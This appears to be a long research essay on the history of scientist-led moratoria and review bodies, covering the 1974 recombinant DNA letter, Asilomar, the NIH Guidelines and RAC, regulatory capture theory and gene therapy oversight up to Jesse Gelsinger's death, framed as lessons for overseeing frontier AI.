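# What became of scientist-led moratoria and review committees, and what it suggests for overseeing frontier AI

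## Background: kinds of restraint and the ways a review body can end

Scientists have several times asked their colleagues to stop a line of research because they feared its consequences. The best-known case began in 1974, when a group of biologists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources in the laboratory. The next year, scientists at the Asilomar conference in California agreed on terms for resuming the work. Later pauses and calls for pauses have concerned research that could make viruses more dangerous, changes to human DNA that children would inherit, transplants of animal organs into people, and artificial intelligence.

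A moratorium is an agreement or call to stop a defined kind of work until stated conditions are met. It is often followed by a review committee, which examines proposed work and advises on it, approves it or refuses it. Twenty or fifty years later, someone may still be reviewing the work, with more or less power than before, or the reviewing may have stopped, for good or bad reasons.

### What gives a restraint its force

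A public statement binds nobody, including the people who sign it. Any effect it has comes through reputation and through journal editors, employers and funders who choose to act on it.

In a voluntary pause, particular laboratories or companies promise to stop, and the pause lasts only as long as each keeps its word. A rival that never joined can continue and may gain by doing so, which gives the participants a reason to reconsider.

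Funding conditions are a stronger restraint, because whoever takes an agency's money has to follow the rules attached to it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has set such conditions for recombinant DNA research since 1976 through the NIH Guidelines. An institution that breaks them can lose its grants, but they don't bind a company with no NIH money, however risky its experiments. A funding pause is a blunter use of the same power, in which the government temporarily refuses to pay for a kind of research at all, though work that others pay for can lawfully continue.

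A legal licensing requirement applies to everyone in the country, whoever funds their research. Britain has regulated research on human embryos this way since the early 1990s. The requirement does not cover research done abroad or research that falls outside the statute's definitions.

The instruments also differ in how easily people can undo them. Signatories can stop following a statement without telling anyone. An agency can usually rewrite its own funding conditions, but repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature. A review committee can serve any of the four, and its power comes from the one it serves. If a committee recommends refusing an experiment and neither a funder nor a regulator acts on that, the experiment can go ahead.

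### How a US advisory committee works

Much of this history is American, and the usual American body is the federal advisory committee, a group of outside members that advises an agency but cannot make binding decisions itself. Congress set the rules for these committees in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now chapter 10 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees* (2024).

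A committee may not meet or take any action until its charter is filed. The charter sets out the committee's purpose, duties, expected cost and the official to whom it reports. A government official must then call or approve every meeting and, if the committee advises an agency, approve the agenda. That official or another must attend, and can adjourn the meeting if they judge that the public interest requires it. Unless a statute or the president provides otherwise, the committee's function is purely advisory, and only the president or a federal officer decides what to do. When a committee that advises the president issues a public report, the Act requires the president or a delegate to tell Congress within a year what action will follow, or why none will. The Act places no such duty on agency heads.

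The committee ends two years after its creation unless the president or the responsible official renews it, and each renewal lasts at most two years. Congress can exempt a committee from this limit by setting a different duration in the statute that creates it.

The committee that descends from the original recombinant DNA panel will expire in September 2027 unless it is renewed. NIH renamed the panel in 2019, and the current charter appears on NIH's page for the *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*. The charter lists the committee's duration as "continuing" but provides that, unless renewed, it "will terminate two years from the date the charter is filed", which was 24 September 2025. The NIH director appoints up to 25 voting members for four-year terms; the page lists 14, including the chair. The committee meets about twice a year to consider issues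 on which NIH asks for advice. Its budget is $208,490 plus four-fifths of one employee's time. It has issued four reports since December 2020.

In return, the Act normally opens committee meetings to the public, lets people file statements, and requires the committee to keep detailed minutes. The public can therefore usually see when an agency ignores its advisers. That can help a committee a good deal when Congress or the press is paying attention, but not if the agency has stopped calling meetings.

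### Five outcomes and their signs

Review bodies change in several ways as they age. The labels for these changes are easy to use loosely, so each one needs a sign that an outsider could check.

| Outcome | Meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ossification | A rule or body stays fixed while the science or the risk changes | Dates of rule revisions, against dates of major changes in the field |
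| Capture | A body comes to serve those it oversees, or a political patron, in place of its stated purpose | Members' jobs, grants and shareholdings; who chose them; whose pressure came before a change in decisions |
| Dormancy | A body exists on paper but lacks members, meetings or cases | Empty seats, minutes, number of cases reviewed each year |
| Dissolution | Someone closes the body or lets its charter lapse | A termination notice or an expired charter |
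| Absorption | The task passes to a government regulator or into law | A statute or regulation naming the new decision-maker, and evidence that it does the same review |

One review body can end in several of these ways. A committee may be inactive for years before an agency dissolves it, and a regulator may have taken over its work in the meantime.

Legal status alone is a poor guide to whether a committee is dormant. A committee that Congress created with no end date still needs a newly approved charter every two years. If it lacks one, the government classes it as "administratively inactive", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. That label catches some dormant committees but misses others. *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a *Nature* analysis carried by Scientific American in April 2026, covers a year in which the Trump administration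 closed more than 100 advisory committees. It also describes two NIH panels that nobody had closed and that would still have appeared on a list of existing committees. NIH's leaders convened neither panel in 2025, though they were cutting thousands of projects and centralising the agency's peer review, and had consulted both panels about upheavals of this kind in the past.

A review body can close because its work is done. The federal regulation on advisory committees, as published by FindLaw, lets an agency head end a committee early after finding either that it has fulfilled its purpose or that it is no longer carrying that purpose out. A charter can run out without either finding, so outsiders can't tell from an expiry date why a committee ended.

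A committee with a finite task, such as writing a set of rules, has finished when the rules exist. For a committee with a standing task, it matters whether cases were still arriving when it closed, and whether anyone reviews them now. If cases had stopped arriving, the reason also matters, because experience may have shown the risk to be small, or the agency may have stopped sending them. A committee can also fail by reviewing harmless work for decades. Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of NIH's science-policy office, criticised the 2025 closures but told *Nature* that some panels do become obsolete "vestiges".

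### Do government bodies die?

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies hardly ever close. Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) recounts that Kaufman found 15% of the 1923 agencies had disappeared. Kaufman acknowledged that the sample leaned towards survivors, because it left out any agency that was founded after 1923 and closed before 1973.

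Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, removed that bias by following the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from birth. Of 426 agencies, 251 had gone by the end of the period. (Lewis gives this as 62%, but the division comes to 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.)

Lewis then asked what raises or lowers an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it ends at a given age if it has lasted that long. The model is h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …), where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at age t and each x describes a circumstance. In the simplest case, x is 1 if the circumstance is present and 0 if it is absent, so its presence multiplies the hazard by e^β. When the president belongs to a different party from the president who was in office when the agency was created, β is 0.52, which raises the hazard by about two-thirds. When one party holds both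 Congress and the White House, β is 0.67 and the hazard roughly doubles. For agencies that Congress created by statute, β is −0.73, which cuts the hazard to about half that of agencies created by executive action. Lewis argues that this is because ending a statutory agency takes legislation, and because such agencies find it easier to build support among legislators.

Boin and colleagues tested how much design matters using 63 bodies founded between 1933 and 1936, in the first years of Roosevelt's New Deal. Sixteen still existed in 2007. Those created by law had lasted 37 years on average and the rest 23, while the eight created by executive or departmental order averaged under nine. This fits Lewis's account of statutes. It fits Lewis's account of politics less well, because 83% of the bodies that ended did so while the Democrats, who had founded them, held both the presidency and Congress,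 so hostile successors can't explain most of the closures. Boin and colleagues found that the effects of design change over an organisation's life, and concluded that the capacity to adapt matters as much as clever design.

The 59% is not an estimate of how many scientific review committees close, because Lewis excluded bodies whose only function was to advise. The point about statutes probably applies more strongly to these committees, because closing a statutory agency takes a vote, while an agency head who opposes an ordinary advisory committee can let it expire after two years.

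Lewis also notes that the functions of an abolished agency usually move elsewhere. In 1995, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, the old railway regulator, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. The end of a body and the end of oversight therefore need separate evidence.

### What it takes to show capture

The economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) is the best-known account of capture. It argued that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Stigler also held that one should infer a policy's true purpose from who gains by it.

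Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this made the charge of capture far too easy to bring, because almost any rule leaves somebody better off. They ask for three things before anyone claims capture: an account of the public interest that others could contest and show to be wrong; a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the special interest; and intentional action by the special interest, not just motive or benefit, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

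Carpenter and Moss give an 1892 letter as an example of weak evidence for regulatory capture. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against seeking the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that such a commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by one observer with a stake in the matter.

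Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the value of regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a complete replacement. Two other kinds of capture matter for science. Corrosive capture loosens rules or weakens enforcement, whereas Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out. Cultural capture works through shared assumptions, so that overseers come to think like the people they oversee, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss apply the same three tests to cultural capture.

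Cultural capture is the hardest kind of capture to judge in a scientific committee, because such committees need experts. NExTRAC's charter, for example, requires a majority of members to know the relevant emerging fields. Members will therefore share some of the researchers' outlook from the start, and this doesn't by itself prove capture. A high approval rate doesn't prove it either. The committee may be compliant, or applicants may have learned what it will refuse and stopped proposing it.

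Carpenter and Moss write mostly about industry, though they allow that other interests can capture a regulator. For a science committee, the politician who controls appointments could be one such interest. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory panel, calling it a "rubber stamp" for drug companies. Scientists and medical organisations objected that some of the replacements had a history of promoting vaccine scepticism, Kennedy's own long-held position. Scientific American reported that a federal judge temporarily blocked the new appointments in March 2026, finding that they probably broke the legal requirement for balanced membership. Both sides were in effect alleging capture of the panel, Kennedy by drug companies and his critics by Kennedy himself. The ruling concerned how Kennedy chose the members and did not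 establish that either had captured the panel.

### Famous cases are not a random sample

Kaufman's problem of missing agencies is worse for scientific moratoria. Lewis suspects that early federal agencies seem durable partly because people remember the ones that still exist and have forgotten others, such as the Grain Futures Administration. Moratoria likewise become well known because eminent people signed them, a scandal followed, or the resulting committee lasted long enough to attract historians. Nobody keeps a register of experiments that a laboratory quietly dropped, or of panels that met twice and lapsed. Half a dozen famous cases therefore can't yield a success rate for self-restraint, but they can show who held which power in each case, and what happened to the restraint once it came under pressure from money, politics or the science itself.

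## The recombinant DNA moratorium and its committee's first decade, 1974 to 1986

### The 1974 letter

The recombinant DNA moratorium began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, decided to put off. In 1971 Berg's group was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One part of the plan was to put the product into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part in the autumn. (Donald Fredrickson directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, so this is partly a participant's account.)

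By June 1973 such experiments had become much easier. At a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that left DNA with "sticky" ends, so that pieces from different sources would join. The scientists still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who convened a one-day meeting in April 1974.

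The outcome was a letter with eleven signatures, published in *Science* that July. In it Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1 would create new plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, if these might give bacteria a toxin or a resistance to antibiotics that they lacked. It also covered combinations of resistance not already found in nature.
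- Type 2 would link DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA that can copy itself.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1974) asked only that researchers "carefully weigh" plans to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, called for an international meeting early in 1975, and acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated.

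The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", although nobody could punish a scientist who ignored the letter. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees. Since nobody inspected laboratories, "universally observed" can only mean that no breach came to light. But there is some direct evidence that people stopped. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, circulated a 16-page memorandum pledging to halt type 1 experiments already under way.

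The moratorium was easy to observe in some respects, because it lasted seven months, everyone knew when the meeting to review it would take place, and only a handful of laboratories could do the work. An earlier, less public arrangement had gone worse. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wanted anyone who received certain hybrid viruses to sign an agreement to take precautions, and NIH adopted the idea for its own laboratories. Fredrickson notes that some of the researchers who signed did not keep to it.

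### Asilomar, February 1975

Berg chose the final list of participants for the meeting at the Asilomar conference centre. About 90 of the scientists were American and 60 came from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they filed no stories until it ended. The organisers limited the agenda to accidental biological hazards and, as Grace notes, explicitly excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people. Members of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

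The participants disagreed sharply about the hazards they did discuss. One working group proposed an elaborate classification of experiments. But James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for the moratorium to end without any such restrictions. Lewis wrote a one-person minority report arguing that experiments with animal-virus DNA should wait for safer host organisms. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, eased the deadlock by promoting the use of bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory.

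On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what might follow an accident, including negligence suits and rules set by the secretary of labor. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organising committee wrote a statement overnight. The next morning an overwhelming majority backed Brenner's proposal that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Just before lunch the whole statement passed, with four or five people voting against it, including Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen.

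The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and matched each class to a set of precautions. It recommended keeping three kinds of work on hold: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. The organisers also wrote that protection should be greatest at the beginning and change as the methods and the assessment of risk changed. Whoever took over the rules would therefore be expected to loosen them if the risks proved lower than first thought.

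NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974 in response to the Berg letter. The committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted its statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### How the NIH Guidelines worked

The RAC spent most of 1975 drafting permanent rules, and Fredrickson issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH acknowledged in its notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, that they were stricter than the terms agreed at Asilomar. They banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms, and required two kinds of containment for each permitted experiment.

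Physical containment relied on the laboratory and its routines. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes four levels. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations. At P3, air flowed inward through the whole laboratory, and at P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

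Biological containment depended on the choice of organism and had three levels. EK1 was *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had grown for decades and that colonises the human gut poorly. EK2 was a K-12 strain altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm that survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals.

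An organism could cause harm only if it escaped the laboratory and survived outside, so a stronger barrier against escape could make up for a weaker barrier against survival, and vice versa. Among the common experiments, the strictest rules applied to cloning random fragments of human or monkey DNA, which might carry an unknown virus. The 1976 Guidelines allowed this either in a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host or in a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host.

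Responsibility started with the scientist. The university's institutional biosafety committee oversaw the scientist, and NIH oversaw the committee. The RAC advised NIH on new host strains, doubtful experiments and changes to the rules, but the NIH director made the final decision. The penalty for breaking the rules was loss of NIH money, and other federal agencies that funded such work soon adopted the same rules for their own grants.

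The rules changed how researchers worked. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and started again with an approved plasmid, and Nicholas Wade reported the breach in *Science* that September. A year later Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard went to Porton Down in England to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the work required a P4 laboratory.

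Fredrickson chose guidelines over regulations because, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he thought scientists would accept them more readily and NIH could revise them more easily as the science moved. The guidelines had a thin legal basis, which the National Institutes of Health's draft environmental impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), gives as the general powers under which the Public Health Service supports research. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for most of this research should not also police it. Maxine Singer (1976), one of the Asilomar organisers, lists DeWitt Stetten, himself a senior NIH official, as the committee's chairman.

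### From near-maximum containment to exemption in five years

The cloning of random human or monkey DNA in *E. coli* K-12 shows how quickly the rules loosened.

| Date | Minimum precautions |
|---|---|
| February 1975 (Asilomar) | Moderate-risk laboratory and an enfeebled host |
| June 1976 | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| December 1978 | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 |
| January 1980 | P1 with EK1 for most such work; notice to the local committee |
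| July 1981 | Exempt, apart from special cases such as toxin genes |

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12. The 1981 exemption therefore took most of the field outside the rules. Representatives of the institutional biosafety committees, which did the reviewing, had requested the exemption in a letter.

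The first revision was slow, even though NIH was free from the formalities of regulation. The RAC began drafting in the spring of 1977, and the new version took effect in December 1978, after two rounds of public comment, a public hearing and an environmental assessment. The 1978 version added a procedure for amendments, which the 1976 version had lacked. Anyone could propose a change, NIH would publish it at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee would debate and vote in public, and an NIH official would decide. Talbot counts a modification roughly every three months from then on.

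In April 1981 the RAC took up a proposal from two molecular biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar. A working group rejected the voluntary code. The RAC developed its own version, which would have dropped the outright prohibitions, but in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a rival text by the working group's chair, Susan Gottesman. Her text simplified the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH money and retained prior review for some experiments.

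### The evidence for loosening

The first reassuring evidence came from older work on *E. coli*. At Asilomar, two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, reported experiments in which the K-12 strain posed a low risk of passing plasmids to other gut bacteria. Experts discussed the strain's safety at length at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. According to Talbot's summary, they agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

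Basic biology also eased fears. In 1977 researchers found that the genes of animals and plants contain long interruptions, which the cell cuts out before it makes a protein. Bacteria can't do this, so a random fragment of human DNA was much less likely than people had feared to make a working protein in *E. coli*.

The most direct test of the fears about viruses used polyoma, which causes tumours in rodents. A group led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH inserted the complete polyoma genome into a weakened K-12 strain. They gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or by injection, then checked them for antibodies to the virus. Very little polyoma is enough to infect a mouse, so a negative result would be some evidence that the bacteria had not transmitted it.

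None of the mice that received the living bacteria became infected. Some mice did become infected when the group injected recombinant DNA containing two copies of the polyoma genome end to end, either purified or carried by bacterial viruses, but this material was far less infectious than polyoma virus itself. Supporters of relaxation took this as good evidence that cloning a virus in K-12 was safer than handling the virus, which laboratories already did. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied in *Nature* later in 1979 that experiments of this kind had not covered all the risks. Their objection was reasonable, since the group had tested one virus in one species of host bacterium. The main results appeared in *Science* in March 1979, so they support the changes of 1980 and 1981 better than the large relaxation of December 1978.

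Talbot writes that by 1983, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over ten years, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. This is strong evidence that the work caused no epidemic, since people would have noticed one, but weaker evidence against a small rise in illness among laboratory workers, which they might well have missed.

### Industry and the bills that failed

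Officials saw at once that the Guidelines did not cover industry. In 1977 a committee of all the federal agencies involved recommended a national law to close that gap, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year. Some would have licensed laboratories, and at least one would have stopped the research until someone had assessed the risk. One Senate bill and one House bill got through full committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A more modest bill in 1980 would only have required companies to tell the government what they were doing, and Congress did not act on it either.

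Part of the trouble was that some members wanted strong penalties and others trusted scientists to govern themselves. Another dispute was over whether federal law should override local rules, since New York State, Maryland and several towns, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, had made the Guidelines mandatory. Meanwhile the perceived risk was falling and scientists were lobbying hard against the bills.

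In January 1980, NIH instead added a voluntary scheme for companies to the Guidelines. A company could register its experiments and its biosafety committee, and NIH would protect its trade secrets. Fifty-one companies had registered committees by 1983. Several also asked permission to exceed the ten-litre limit to make insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and NIH approved these requests on the RAC's advice.

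The National Library of Medicine states that federal agencies "compelled" private laboratories to follow the rules. Johnson and Talbot, writing at the time, both describe industry's compliance as voluntary. They are more likely to be right, because the 1980 bill would otherwise have had little purpose. Companies also had reasons to comply that did not depend on the RAC. They would need the Food and Drug Administration's approval for any drug they made, and an accident while breaking the rules could have led to ruinous lawsuits.

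### The charge of capture

Critics have long argued that scientists, and later companies, bent this system to their own ends. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos counts this criticism among three competing readings of Asilomar, which see it as a model of self-government, a needless disruption of research, or an elitist and self-serving attempt to avoid regulation.

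Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) is an early scholarly version of the third reading. Krimsky argued that the scientists who raised the alarm also kept control of the terms of the debate, and so turned a question of social policy into a technical one about laboratory safety. The guest list and agenda at Asilomar support his argument.

Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) goes further, concentrating on the risk meetings of 1976 to 1978. In her account, scientists meeting in Bethesda in 1976 and then at Falmouth narrowed the question to whether K-12 could become an epidemic pathogen, the hazard they could most confidently dismiss. One participant at Bethesda called the exercise molecular politics, not molecular biology. After Falmouth, the chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to NIH reporting unanimous agreement on the epidemic question. Some of those present wrote separately to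 say they had not ruled out other hazards, such as the transfer of recombinant DNA from K-12 to hardier bacteria. Advocates of looser rules nevertheless used the consensus to argue against the bills in Congress. Wright treats biomedical research as an "affected industry" that lobbied as any other industry would.

Carpenter and Moss's three tests help show what these accounts do and don't establish. Intentional action is clear with the bills, since scientific societies organised to weaken or stop them and succeeded. Policy also shifted in the direction scientists preferred. The critics have more trouble showing that this shift went against the public interest, because the feared hazards never appeared. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had no grants at stake, found in 1981 that the early fears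 were largely ill-founded, though the techniques were not risk-free.

Hindsight can't fully settle this, because a committee could make a lucky decision on poor evidence. Fredrickson himself argues that later safety should not count in judging Asilomar. The evidence available in December 1978 was good for relaxing the rules on ordinary K-12 work, but thinner on animal viruses. Wright's case is therefore strongest as an argument about cultural capture, in which molecular biologists decided which risks deserved study. It does not show that the public would have been safer under the 1976 rules.

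The argument that industry captured the RAC is weaker for the early years. Few companies were doing this work when the RAC drafted its first big relaxation of its rules in 1977, although some commercial interests already existed. Cohen and Boyer had applied for a patent on their technique in 1974, and Boyer had co-founded Genentech in 1976. Commercial pressure more plausibly influenced the later changes, especially those for large-scale production.

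The committee's membership also broadened, which a captured body would be expected to resist. The original RAC had 14 members, all scientists, and at its own suggestion it added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, asked for a broader committee. It grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. Ray Thornton, a former congressman, became chairman, and Krimsky became a member. Each institutional biosafety committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution.

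Fredrickson accepted the lay members with reservations but later valued them for easing the political tension. They did not slow the loosening of the rules, since the changes of 1980 and 1981 both came after they had joined. The votes alone don't show whether the evidence persuaded them or they deferred to the scientists on technical questions.

### Field tests, a lawsuit and the move to regulators

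By 1982 the RAC's original task was shrinking because *E. coli* K-12 was exempt. Researchers also wanted to take recombinant organisms out of the laboratory. NIH had assured the public in 1976 that "deliberate release of organisms into the environment is prohibited", but the 1978 revision let the director grant exceptions. By 1983 releases were allowed if the RAC reviewed them and NIH approved them.

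Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked NIH for permission to spray potato plants with altered *Pseudomonas syringae*. The ordinary bacterium makes a protein that helps ice crystals form, which can cause frost damage on crops. The scientists had deleted the gene for this protein and hoped the altered bacteria would crowd out the ordinary ones. In October 1982 the RAC voted 7 to 5 for the test, with two abstentions, and NIH held back its approval. The applicants revised their plan, the RAC backed it unanimously in April 1983, and NIH approved it in June.

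Jeremy Rifkin, a prominent critic of biotechnology, and several environmental groups sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. NIH had published an impact statement for the original Guidelines, but had assumed in it that organisms would stay contained. In May 1984 Judge John Sirica, of the federal district court in Washington, stopped the Berkeley experiment and barred NIH from approving any other release. In February 1985 an appeals court lifted the wider ban on approvals but upheld the order against the Berkeley experiment, finding that NIH had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread.

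The injunction also exposed the old gap in oversight of industry, since it could stop only tests that needed NIH's approval. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company, was developing the same kind of bacteria as a commercial product. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated the bacteria as a pesticide under existing law and gave the company a permit in November 1985. In spring 1986, the EPA learned that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its Oakland headquarters. The agency suspended the permit and fined the company, neither of which NIH could have done.

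In June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which made this division of labour general. The EPA would handle microbial pesticides and certain other microbes, the Department of Agriculture plants, plant pests and veterinary products, and the Food and Drug Administration food and drugs. The framework said that regulators should judge a product by its properties, not by the technique used to make it, and that existing laws were mostly adequate. This gave the government binding power over companies without the statute that Congress had failed to pass, but only where an older law applied.

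Agencies with legal powers fully absorbed the RAC's case-by-case review of field releases. A new committee was supposed to coordinate these agencies, but Fredrickson reports that by 1990 the EPA was refusing to attend its meetings until the committee was reformed. NIH kept its rules for contained laboratory research, though most of that research was already exempt. The RAC had meanwhile found another task, which *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* dates to April 1983, the same month as the second Berkeley vote. The committee agreed then to help NIH respond to a report proposing that the RAC review experiments to put DNA into human patients.

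## Gene therapy review and the end of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

### How the committee came to review gene therapy

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, by altering the genes of their bone marrow cells. One patient was in Israel and the other in Italy, and Cline did not have approval from his university's ethics committee. NIH later took away some of his grants.

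That same summer, leaders of Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations wrote to President Carter about the prospect of engineering human beings. A presidential commission on medical ethics studied the question and published *Splicing Life* in November 1982. The commission saw little new in principle about altering the body cells of a sick patient, but it wanted public monitoring of the field and suggested a RAC with a broader remit as one option. The RAC's work overseeing laboratory research was shrinking by then.

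The RAC set up a working group on human gene therapy in 1984. In 1985 it issued a list of questions that every applicant had to answer about the laboratory evidence, the choice of patients, consent and privacy. It also announced that it would not consider proposals to alter eggs, sperm or embryos. An applicant needed approval from two local bodies, the institutional biosafety committee and the institutional review board (the ethics committee that protects research participants). The RAC then debated the protocol in public and voted, and the NIH director made the final decision.

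The first human gene transfer under these rules took place in May 1989, when Steven Rosenberg, French Anderson and Michael Blaese put a bacterial gene into cancer patients' white blood cells to track the cells through the body. The first trial meant to treat a disease began in September 1990, with a four-year-old girl who had adenosine deaminase deficiency, an inherited failure of the immune system.

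James Wilson, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attended the review meetings for these experiments. He later became one of the best-known scientists in the field, and he or his collaborators presented to the RAC ten times. In a 2018 commentary, he describes a committee of scientists, doctors, ethicists, theologians and patient advocates whose meetings "often became theatrical and, at times, quite contentious". Many reporters came, and patients and their families testified about the diseases being discussed.

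### A public review beside a confidential one

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the same trials because it treated gene therapies as drugs. Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States must apply to the FDA, which can stop the trial. The FDA's power came from statute and covered everyone, whereas companies without NIH money did not have to submit their protocols to the RAC, though they often did.

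The FDA also had to keep its dealings with applicants confidential, while the RAC worked in public. Wilson recalls that the RAC's recommendations sometimes conflicted with what the FDA had told a research team in private. FDA staff attended RAC meetings but could not lawfully comment on the agency's private conversations with applicants. No procedure existed for settling these conflicts, so trials started late.

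Harold Varmus, who became NIH director in 1993, came to think that the double review was not worth the effort. By 1995 the RAC had approved around a hundred protocols, and NIH had begun to let routine ones skip the full committee. A panel he commissioned reported that December that no trial had yet clearly shown that gene therapy worked, although researchers and companies had often implied otherwise. The finding reflected badly on the RAC as well as the researchers, because the committee's review had evidently not kept weak science out of the clinic.

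In July 1996 Varmus proposed to abolish the committee. Objectors argued that the country would lose its only public forum on gene therapy, and NIH settled on a compromise that took effect in October 1997. The RAC survived but shrank from 25 members to 15. It could still pick unusual protocols for public discussion, and researchers still had to send NIH their protocols and report serious adverse events. But the RAC and the NIH director no longer approved or refused trials, which left the FDA alone to decide for the federal government.

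(Wilson dates the loss of approval power to an Institute of Medicine review in 2015. That is about eighteen years too late, and the review in question came out before 2015.)

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder in which ammonia builds up in the blood. Drugs and a low-protein diet kept it under control. He knew that the safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where Wilson directed the gene therapy institute, would not cure him, but he volunteered anyway. On 13 September 1999, doctors infused a weakened adenovirus, a type of cold virus, carrying a working copy of the gene into the artery that supplies his liver. His immune system reacted severely, and he died four days later.

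The RAC had reviewed this trial in December 1995, when it could still refuse it. Some members disliked the idea of giving the virus to volunteers who were fairly well. Sheryl Gay Stolberg reported in *The New York Times Magazine* in November 1999 that the researchers had agreed, as a compromise, to infuse the virus into the general bloodstream rather than directly into the liver. The FDA later had them return to infusing the liver directly, reasoning that the virus would end up there anyway. Nobody told the RAC, which Varmus was reorganising and which had not met for a year.

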